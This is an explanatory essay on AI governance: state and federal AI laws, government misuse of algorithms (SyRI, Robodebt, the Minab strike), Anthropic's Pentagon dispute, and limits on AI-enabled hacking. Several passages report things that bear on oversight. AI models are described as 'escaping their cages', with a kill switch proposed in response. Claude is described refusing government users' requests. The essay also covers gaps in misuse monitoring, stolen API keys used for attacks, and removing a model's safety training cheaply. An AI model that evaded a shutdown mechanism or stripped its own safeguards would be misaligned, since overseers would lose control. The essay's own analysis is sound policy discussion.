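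### Objections to regulating

Critics often complain that law is too slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations. This is a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes and put them in documents like the code of practice, which officials can revise without a new law. Legislatures can sometimes move quickly, as California did when it passed SB 53 in under nine months.

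There is evidence that regulation can reduce innovation. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) estimated that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps probably had little value, but the burden of such laws tends to fall on small companies. The state laws on frontier AI mostly avoid this with their $500 million threshold. A company that spends billions on training can afford to write a safety framework. A delayed release would be a much larger burden, but none of the three state laws requires a company to wait for approval.

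Lobbying is a better reason for pessimism. It helps explain why the laws' penalties are so small, though it doesn't make the laws pointless. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After the industry objected, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that cut both maximums by 90%. A political fund backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation, while Anthropic has given $20 million to a group on the other side.

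Companies also warn that they will move. Moving its offices wouldn't exempt a developer from the AI Act, which applies to any company that sells to European customers. A developer can withhold products from the EU, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, but for most companies that would mean giving up a lot of revenue to avoid some paperwork. The threat to move is more credible when a company trains a model abroad and uses it only internally, because the model has no European customers.

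Finally, companies complain about having to follow different rules in each state. The three laws on frontier developers don't conflict much, since a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually satisfy both New York and California. But if all 50 states passed their own laws, complying could become difficult. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He can't repeal those laws himself, and Congress has been reluctant to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

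### What Congress might pass

Several federal bills would go further than the states. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to build in a way to shut their systems down. Rep. Ted Lieu is one of its sponsors, and an article on his office's site, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue for it. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), takes the opposite view. A switch would be a tempting target for hackers, and using it could be dangerous once hospitals and power companies depend on the model. These risks are better reasons to guard the switch and keep backups than to have no way to stop a model that is attacking other people's computers.

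*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner want a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Even at that rate, a company that skipped one required test for 30 days would owe at most $7.5 million. It would have to commit 27 such violations at once for the fine to exceed a gain of $200 million.

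Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators wouldn't need a license. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. In June, days before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block models that outside assessments found unacceptably risky. He also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic has an obvious reason to want a judge involved after losing its best product to a secret letter. But "imminent" is a very high standard. If evaluators thought a model had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within two years, most people would want someone to stop its release, but a court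 might well find that the risk wasn't imminent.

The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. A federal law with weak duties could cancel stronger ones in Illinois or New York and leave companies less constrained than they are now. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centers. Any bill they pass will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

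## Can governments be bound?

Legislators who write rules for AI companies also decide whether those rules apply to the state, and they usually exempt the military and intelligence agencies. In other areas, courts, parliaments and auditors can hold a government to its own laws. Companies can refuse to sell it software, and other states can press it to accept a treaty. Lawsuits in the Netherlands and Australia have ended harmful welfare systems, although the Australian system ran for more than three years first. Armed forces have chosen most of the limits on their own use of AI in war.

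### What the laws leave out

The European Union's AI Act covers public bodies, so its rules for high-risk systems apply to a welfare office or an immigration service as well as to a bank. But Article 2 excludes any system supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion a little, because if an army lends its image-recognition software to the ordinary police, the Act applies to what the police do with it.

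A government could still stretch the exclusion by calling the surveillance of protesters a matter of national security, and the protesters might never find out. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument, ruling that governments that made phone companies keep or hand over customers' data couldn't escape EU privacy law just by citing national security. The court would have to decide how far that reasoning applies to the AI Act, whose exclusion is more explicit.

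Even where the Act applies, each member state decides how far regulators may fine its public bodies. A fine is an odd sanction for a ministry because taxpayers provide the money. An order to stop using the system would probably worry officials more than a fine.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty doesn't cover national defense. States also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. This condition adds little because states already have those duties.

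For everything else that public authorities do with AI, and that contractors do on their behalf, a state that joins must:

1. assess the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and keep reducing them;
2. document any system that could significantly affect people's rights, and give those people enough information to contest a decision;
3. give them an effective way to complain to the authorities;
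4. tell people, where appropriate, that they are dealing with a machine;
5. consider whether to ban some uses.

Each state chooses whether to apply these duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Convention has no court. Its members report to one another within two years of joining and periodically after that. The older European Convention on Human Rights puts more pressure on most European governments, because people can take them to the court in Strasbourg.

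The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council members, before it takes effect. The EU, Britain, Israel and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. A year after the treaty opened, none of the signatories had ratified it. Until a state ratifies, its signature obliges it only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose.

### SyRI and Robodebt

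SyRI ("system risk indication") was a Dutch system that let authorities link 17 categories of data about people, including their jobs, taxes, benefits, debts and housing. It then flagged those who looked likely to be committing fraud so that investigators could examine them. The government used it in poorer areas, and one project covered two Rotterdam neighborhoods with about 25,000 residents. Officials had no duty to tell people they had been flagged, so nobody outside the government could count them.

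A coalition of civil rights and privacy groups sued the state in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had refused to reveal how the system calculated risk, so neither the judges nor the residents could check whether it discriminated. The state didn't appeal, and SyRI ended. Dutch law helped by letting organizations sue in the public interest, since residents can't challenge a flag they don't know about.

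The judgment awarded no compensation, and it didn't stop the Dutch legislature from passing another data-sharing law, which critics call "Super SyRI". In force since March 2025, the law lets public bodies and companies pool data to fight fraud and organized crime, with more safeguards than SyRI had.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more damage with much simpler software that used no machine learning. From 2016 the government took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported when claiming benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and claimed unemployment benefits from January to June. She correctly reported no income for those months, but the software credited her with A$1,000 every fortnight and calculated a debt. People in her position then had to prove the debt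 wrong, often with payslips from years earlier.

The government claimed at least A$1.76 billion this way from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Some people appealed and won. From March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings, and because the tribunal didn't publish that kind of decision, other people couldn't use them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, also investigated in 2017 but did not find the scheme unlawful. A royal commission later concluded that officials had misled the ombudsman's office.

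In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that such a debt was invalid, but only because Deanna Amato had brought a case, represented by the public service Victoria Legal Aid. Refunds began in 2020. A settlement in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation, less than A$300 for each person who had paid. In September 2025, nine years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the royal commission had uncovered what officials knew about the legal problems. The commission had also heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

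A right of appeal like the one drafted earlier for a health insurer would not have been enough here, because the government could lose one appeal, cancel that debt and keep using the same formula on everyone else. People also need a way to challenge the formula itself, and appeal bodies need to publish their rulings.

Auditors can examine a whole system without waiting for a victim to complain. The Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six failed its basic requirements. Two years later it counted 433 AI systems in the central government. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of them, and only 5% were in the public register. The auditors can embarrass a ministry with these findings, but they can't order it to stop using a system.

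Parliaments can remove the people in charge. *Don't Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights* (Hickok and Hu, 2024) describes a separate Dutch scandal, in which the tax authorities used a self-learning algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. They wrongly demanded money from tens of thousands of families, many of them poor or from ethnic minorities. Authorities took more than a thousand of these families' children into foster care. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office until 2024.

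### Britain's gaps in redress

The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people in Britain could easily face the same problems. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes British law on AI as "patchy and confused". People often don't know that AI has affected them. Those who do may be unable to show what caused the harm, because nobody can explain why the system produced its result. Many regulators each deal with part of the problem, but none coordinates the others, so some people can't get redress from anyone. The committee's examples from government include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and ethnic minority people.

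The committee wants an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also wants to stop developers from passing their legal liability on to the organizations that use their systems. This would help a small council that can't inspect the software it buys. But it could also give public officials somebody else to blame, as the Detroit police chief blamed his detectives. In Robodebt the state designed the formula, so no supplier could reasonably have taken responsibility. A sensible law would hold the developer responsible for how the system works and the agency responsible for choosing to use it on people.

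The committee can only make recommendations. British governments normally have a majority in the House of Commons, so a government that doesn't want the bill can ignore the report.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Welfare claimants can at least take their government to court. People whom a foreign army bombs usually can't.

Palantir builds the Maven Smart System for the US military. The system combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and uses AI to help find and suggest targets. It grew out of the drone-footage project that Google employees protested in 2018. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Newsweek reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

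One strike that day hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, which found that two Tomahawk missiles had hit the school and its grounds. At least 123 children died. Counts of the total death toll range from 150 to 175, and a UN mission put it at 157, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The UN mission and the American officials who spoke to Bloomberg attribute the strike to the United States, though President Trump at first blamed Iran.

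The causes are less certain, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg they blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline is misleading, because AI was only one of the four causes the officials named. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

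It is also unclear who approved the target and what that person checked. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Amodei has said that a human always does. Even if they are right, we would still know little about how good the decision was. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needs three hours to check a target properly, a thousand targets take 3,000 hours, or 375 eight-hour shifts. Planners may have checked many of the targets in the weeks before the war, so the real pace could have been slower. But more time would not have helped an officer who compared Maven's recommendation with the same outdated records that Maven used. She would have needed a recent picture or a colleague whose job was to look for civilians, and the staff cuts had reportedly affected the office that protects civilians.

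EconoTimes reports that the UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A genuine mistake isn't usually a crime, so whether this strike was one depends on what the officers knew and which warnings, if any, they ignored. The unpublished inquiry probably contains the best evidence on both.

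Nobody outside the administration has yet obtained the findings of the investigation into the Iran school strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the investigation opened in March and that the Pentagon held up a related intelligence review. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported on 13 July that members of Congress had demanded the findings. The Pentagon still had not released them by late November. American law shields the military from nearly all lawsuits over combat, and neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. That leaves Congress, which can subpoena documents and withhold money. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could do so from January.

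### Anthropic's two limits

The day before the strike, the US government had tried to cut off Anthropic, one of its suppliers, for refusing to remove limits on military AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

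In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. In January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

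On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The supply-chain label is for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems, so it was hard to reconcile with the second threat, which treated Anthropic as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

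Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. So far, Anthropic has won in one court and lost in the other.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocks the ban |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refuses to suspend the Pentagon's separate exclusion of Claude |
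| 27 August | Lin rules that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair hearing |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the separate exclusion by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Lin called the government's broad measures "illegal and baseless". She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a risk, which it would be unlikely to do with a suspected saboteur. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit majority held in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, and that doing so does not violate free speech.

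The judges also seem to disagree about how much control Anthropic has over Claude in government hands. Lin found that Anthropic has no access to the model once the military installs it, can't see how the military uses it and can't enforce its terms by technical means. The D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both can be true, since a model can still refuse certain requests because of its training after the company has lost all access to it. However, Lin attributed the refusals at one agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to its use of the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

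The rulings have affected the law more than the Pentagon's conduct. After Lin's first order, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported in April that the military was using Claude, the product it had called a security risk, in the war with Iran, during a six-month period for replacing it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the president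 in three major cases since 2018.

### Can a supplier restrain a state, and should it?

Anthropic's terms specified what the Pentagon must not do. They did not meet the next condition for a binding rule, because Anthropic had no way to detect a breach. If an analyst had used Claude to search Americans' messages, the company could have learned of it only from a leak. Its only real sanction was to stop supplying the model, and Hegseth had already told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. A supplier's refusal restrains a government only if other suppliers also refuse or their products are much worse.

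Restrictions in the model's training are harder to evade because they work without anyone watching. But the part of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning that hurt Anthropic most was about these restrictions. If that ruling stands, a supplier whose restrictions actually stop military actions will be easier to exclude than one whose restrictions exist only on paper. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

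It is harder to say whether a company *should* have this power. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. A commander also needs to know before a battle what her software will do, and a supplier who could withdraw it partway through would have power over soldiers' lives. Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

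Still, "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does. American agencies have bought from commercial brokers location data that they would have needed a warrant to demand from a phone company. No federal statute specifically bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can change the directive itself.

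Anthropic's two limits also differ in kind. The limit on autonomous weapons was mostly a statement about reliability, which a manufacturer usually understands best and a buyer should want to hear. The limit on surveillance was mostly a judgment about what a government ought to do to its citizens. An AI company has no special authority on that question, but it has the same right as any other business to turn down the work. Lin's ruling is about right in letting the Pentagon buy from another company but not try to ruin Anthropic. It would be better still for Congress to put both limits into law, so that they applied to every supplier and didn't depend on one company's conscience.

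### Autonomous weapons at the UN

A limit on autonomous weapons could also come from other states. Diplomats have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. They use the term for weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A drone that a soldier launches over a valley to find and destroy whatever it classifies as a tank would count, but a machine gun that he aims by remote control would not.

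The treaty's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a decision to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But because members decide by consensus, any member can block a text. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons.

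Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the last days:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, somebody had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
3. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", which few delegates could explain, and then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
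4. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three both had gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

An expert group will draft that instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it binds anyone. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate. Løvold, who plainly favors a treaty, thinks its supporters should now pursue one elsewhere. The ambassador has a point, because a drafting task with dates is more than earlier meetings produced. But Russia and the United States can use their vetoes again in 2028, and the text gives them no reason not to.

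The supporters can cite two precedents. States tired of needing consensus left the same forum to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither Russia nor the United States joined either treaty. The bans still stigmatized the weapons and reduced their production, but such bans may not last when members feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the mine ban since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An autonomous weapons ban would also be harder to check than a mine ban, because a software update could allow a drone that once needed human approval to attack without it. Treaties to limit AI development itself raise similar problems on a larger scale.

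### Purchasing rules

A government that wants to restrain itself can start with its own contracts. Agencies buy most of their AI from companies, so they can refuse to buy systems that fail certain tests. Hickok and Hu argue that this could work faster than legislation and would spread, because American states and cities often copy federal purchasing rules and buy from the same vendors.

Hickok and Hu give the example of Randal Reid, whom police in Georgia arrested in 2022 on suspicion of stealing purses in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Facial recognition software had picked him out, and he spent a week in jail. As far as they could discover, the Louisiana sheriff's office had bought the software without testing how well it performed there or what harm it might do. Under their proposal, an agency would first have to show that AI solves the problem better than other methods. It would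 then assess the effects on the people concerned and reduce any harms. If it couldn't reduce them, it would not buy the system. The vendor would disclose its training data and test results before the agency signed, because the agency has little leverage afterwards. Assessments would continue through the contract, perhaps as a condition of renewal.

These rules would add work to an already slow process, and some vendors might stay away, though Hickok and Hu doubt that many would abandon the largest buyer in the world. A bigger weakness is that purchasing rules don't cover what the state builds for itself. An acceptance test on a few hundred old cases with known payslips would have shown within days that Robodebt's formula was wrong. But the government designed that scheme itself, so it would have had to impose the test on its own department.

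The US government has since adopted part of this. The White House budget office issued rules on buying AI in 2024, and the Trump administration replaced them in April 2025 but kept some of the protections. For AI that strongly affects people's rights or safety, agencies must test the system, assess its impact and offer a way to appeal. They are supposed to stop using any system that doesn't comply. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive the requirements, and they don't apply to national security systems.

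An administration can also rewrite such rules without Congress's approval, and it can use purchasing power to remove limits as easily as to add them. Hegseth's order of January 2026, which was also a purchasing rule, removed limits.

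## Can hackers be bound?

Companies and governments nearly always claim to follow the rules on AI. Hackers, meaning everyone who uses AI unlawfully, reject those rules, so codes of ethics and voluntary commitments don't restrain them. Others can still punish hackers, deny them access to the most capable models, or limit the damage from their attacks.

### How often do hackers face charges?

The most recent detailed figures come from England and Wales. In the year to March 2025, the authorities recorded 55,576 offences under the Computer Misuse Act, which covers hacking and malicious software. According to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*, 61 offences ended in a charge or summons, about one for every 900 recorded. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) puts that year's rate for crimes with a direct victim, such as burglary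 or assault, at 6.3%, nearly 60 times as high. The newer bulletin omits computer misuse because the police are changing their reporting system.

The 61 may include offences from earlier years, and the Metropolitan Police's data are incomplete. But most victims probably never go to the police. The Office for National Statistics estimated from a survey that there were about 692,000 incidents of computer misuse in a year, more than 12 times the recorded number.

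A hacker's chance of getting caught can be much higher than the charge rate for each offence, because one person can commit hundreds of offences. If each offence carried an independent 0.11% chance of a charge, someone who committed 500 would have a 42% chance of facing at least one charge. In practice the risk is very uneven, and a teenager in Leeds faces much more of it than a gang in Moscow.

American figures are harder to interpret. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* reports that federal courts sentenced 2,590 people between 2014 and 2021 for offences involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web, while the FBI received more than a million cybercrime complaints in 2025. The years don't match, and many of those complaints concern ordinary fraud. The World Economic Forum's *Fighting cybercrime* (2019) includes an often-quoted estimate that only 0.05% of American cybercrime leads to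 prosecution, but that figure is too old to rely on.

Police forces are also short of investigators. Knowles (2026), in *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England*, reports that each full-time specialist in England and Wales now has to deal with 448 fraud and computer misuse offences a year, or almost two every working day. In 2020 the figure was about 311 a year.

### Attribution and safe havens

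To convict a hacker, investigators have to trace the attack to a machine and then prove who was using it. Attackers make this difficult by spreading their servers across countries that don't cooperate. Requests for evidence from abroad can take so long that the data are gone before anyone answers, and many victims never kept good records. An intelligence agency may know who was responsible but be unwilling to reveal its sources in court.

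AI has made a skillful attack less useful to investigators as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individuals attacking many victims in campaigns that would have required a skilled team a year earlier.

Even when prosecutors can name a hacker, they may not be able to arrest him. In May 2024 American prosecutors indicted Dmitry Khoroshev as the alleged administrator of LockBit, a group that locked victims' files and demanded money to release them. LockBit had taken more than $500 million from over 2,500 victims. Khoroshev is probably still in Russia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. TechTarget notes that recent convictions have mostly been of mid-level criminals in countries that cooperate. Deniss Zolotarjovs, who negotiated ransoms, received eight and a half years in prison after Georgia handed him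 over. North Korea is an even harder case because its government profits from its hackers' thefts. Its Lazarus Group stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

When police can't arrest hackers, they can still seize their servers. In the months after a ten-country operation against the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, ransom payments to the group fell by 79%. But other groups soon took its place, and the number of ransomware groups claiming victims rose from 98 in 2024 to 138 in 2025.

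### What the two conventions add

The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty from 2001, requires its members to outlaw hacking and help each other investigate it. According to the Council of Europe, this cooperation covers any crime with electronic evidence, including murder. CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026) counts 82 parties. The treaty has also influenced countries that never joined. The Council of Europe reports that 134 states had updated their criminal laws in line with it by December 2025, up from 70 in 2013.

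A newer protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime would let investigators get evidence faster by asking companies in other member states for some data directly. CADE's *Costa Rica ratifies Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* reports that the protocol needs five ratifications to take effect and that Costa Rica's was only the fourth. Russia and China haven't joined even the original convention.

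The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is open to every country. By early December 2026, 96 countries had signed it, but only three of the 40 needed to bring it into force had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The United States hasn't signed. Once in force, the convention would give countries with no other agreement between them a way to request evidence from each other.

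The convention wouldn't end safe havens. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. If Russia refused to extradite one, the convention would require it to submit the case to its own prosecutors if the requesting country asked, but nobody could make them pursue it seriously. Russia proposed the treaty, and Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026) reports that Russia plans to ratify it with reservations.

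A wider treaty could also help governments pursue their critics. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes proposals to add new crimes before anyone has tested the existing text. China wants to criminalize deliberately spreading false information with AI. Russia's proposed additions include extremism, offences involving "historical content", and a catch-all for other unlawful acts that cause substantial harm. A government that decides for itself what is false or extremist could use such a treaty to seek a journalist's data from abroad.

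New offences for AI may not be necessary. The convention's wording is neutral about technology, so breaking into a computer is a crime whether a person or an AI agent does it. Britain wants states to show that existing treaties, including this convention, leave a gap before adding anything, which seems a sensible test. A UN meeting in January will consider whether to negotiate the protocol.

### What AI companies catch, and what they miss

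A company that runs a model on its own servers can act without waiting for a court. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious accounts and ban them, check customers' identities, or limit its most capable models to customers it trusts.

Refusals work best for requests that hardly anyone has a good reason to make. In cybersecurity, an engineer testing her employer's network and a thief attacking it may ask for much the same help. A model that refuses both leaves the engineer worse off, while the thief may find another tool.

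Monitoring can catch patterns that a single request doesn't reveal. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to write malicious software. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024. But the companies' reports show that they often acted only after people had suffered harm.

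| Case that Anthropic disclosed | What the attackers did |
| --- | --- |
| A criminal extorting money (August 2025) | Stole data from at least 17 organizations |
| A suspected Chinese state group (November 2025) | Attacked about 30 organizations and got into a few |
| A suspected Russian espionage operation (September 2026) | Targeted more than 20 organizations, and took over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
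| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group (September 2026) | Took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider, and more than a terabyte from another company |

Anthropic says it disrupted all the operations in its September report, improved its safeguards and, where appropriate, warned the authorities. But the report covers only the attackers the company noticed, and a banned customer can go to another provider. Monitoring also has to be faster than a weekly review of suspicious accounts, because one ShinyHunters affiliate collected login credentials from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

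Identity checks let a company give security professionals more help than it gives strangers. OpenAI began a program of this kind, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. But hackers can steal a verified customer's access. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers used a victim's stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Checking the customer's identity would not have stopped them, and the provider would have had to notice a sudden change in how the key was being used.

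### The limited release of Mythos

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. It gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to around 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It wanted them to fix the flaws before attackers had a model that could find them. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

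The restriction was breached almost at once. Bloomberg reported that month that a small group of unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor's systems. The partners' contractors therefore needed to be checked as carefully as the partners.

By September, Anthropic had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or its more widely available sibling, Fable. The only misuse case involving either was illicit distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model. This is encouraging, although it again depends on what Anthropic could detect. It also means that the attackers in the September report did all their damage with Anthropic's ordinary models, and withholding the best model does not prevent such attacks.

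### Models that nobody can recall

None of these controls work once a developer publishes a model's weights. People can run an open-weight model on their own machines, where the developer has no account to ban and no log to read. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can't recall the copies. Users can also train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, with little loss of its general abilities. This is a weakest-participant problem, because a single publisher can supply every hacker.

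For now, open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek's V4 Pro, then one of the strongest open models, about eight months behind. The estimates may differ partly because the center used some unpublished tests, which developers can't prepare for. Both estimates predate the newest models, but three to eight months is a reasonable working range. If that range holds, open models would match April's Mythos between July and December 2026.

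That gives the maker of a major browser time to fix a lot of flaws, but whether its customers benefit depends on how quickly they install the fixes. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organizations had fully fixed only about 54% of the serious flaws it examined in devices that connect them to the internet, and the median repair took 32 days. A three-month lead is enough for an organization that takes 32 days, but it doesn't help one that never installs the fix.

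### The case for publishing anyway

The lag could also be a reason to want more open models. Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that an AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer, and nobody can build a computer that can't be used to type a blackmail letter. The only way to guarantee that people won't misuse a model is to keep it from them and offer a narrow service instead. The companies that own the full model can then study it, alter it and use it to build better ones, while everyone else falls further behind. People who want power will try to join those companies or steal from them. Howard feared that such groups could become more powerful than any state.

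Howard also thought openness would make people safer. Most people aren't criminals, and if security researchers and biologists everywhere could examine the best models, they would find dangers that one company's staff had missed. Depending on a few companies also creates a few points at which everything can fail. He wanted the law to punish harmful uses and require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

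Events have strengthened parts of this argument. The suspension of Fable in June 2026 showed how suddenly customers can lose a closed model. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers would have kept it, and wouldn't have had to send patients' records to another company. With the Mythos release, one supplier also chose to give some of the world's richest companies first use of a powerful tool.

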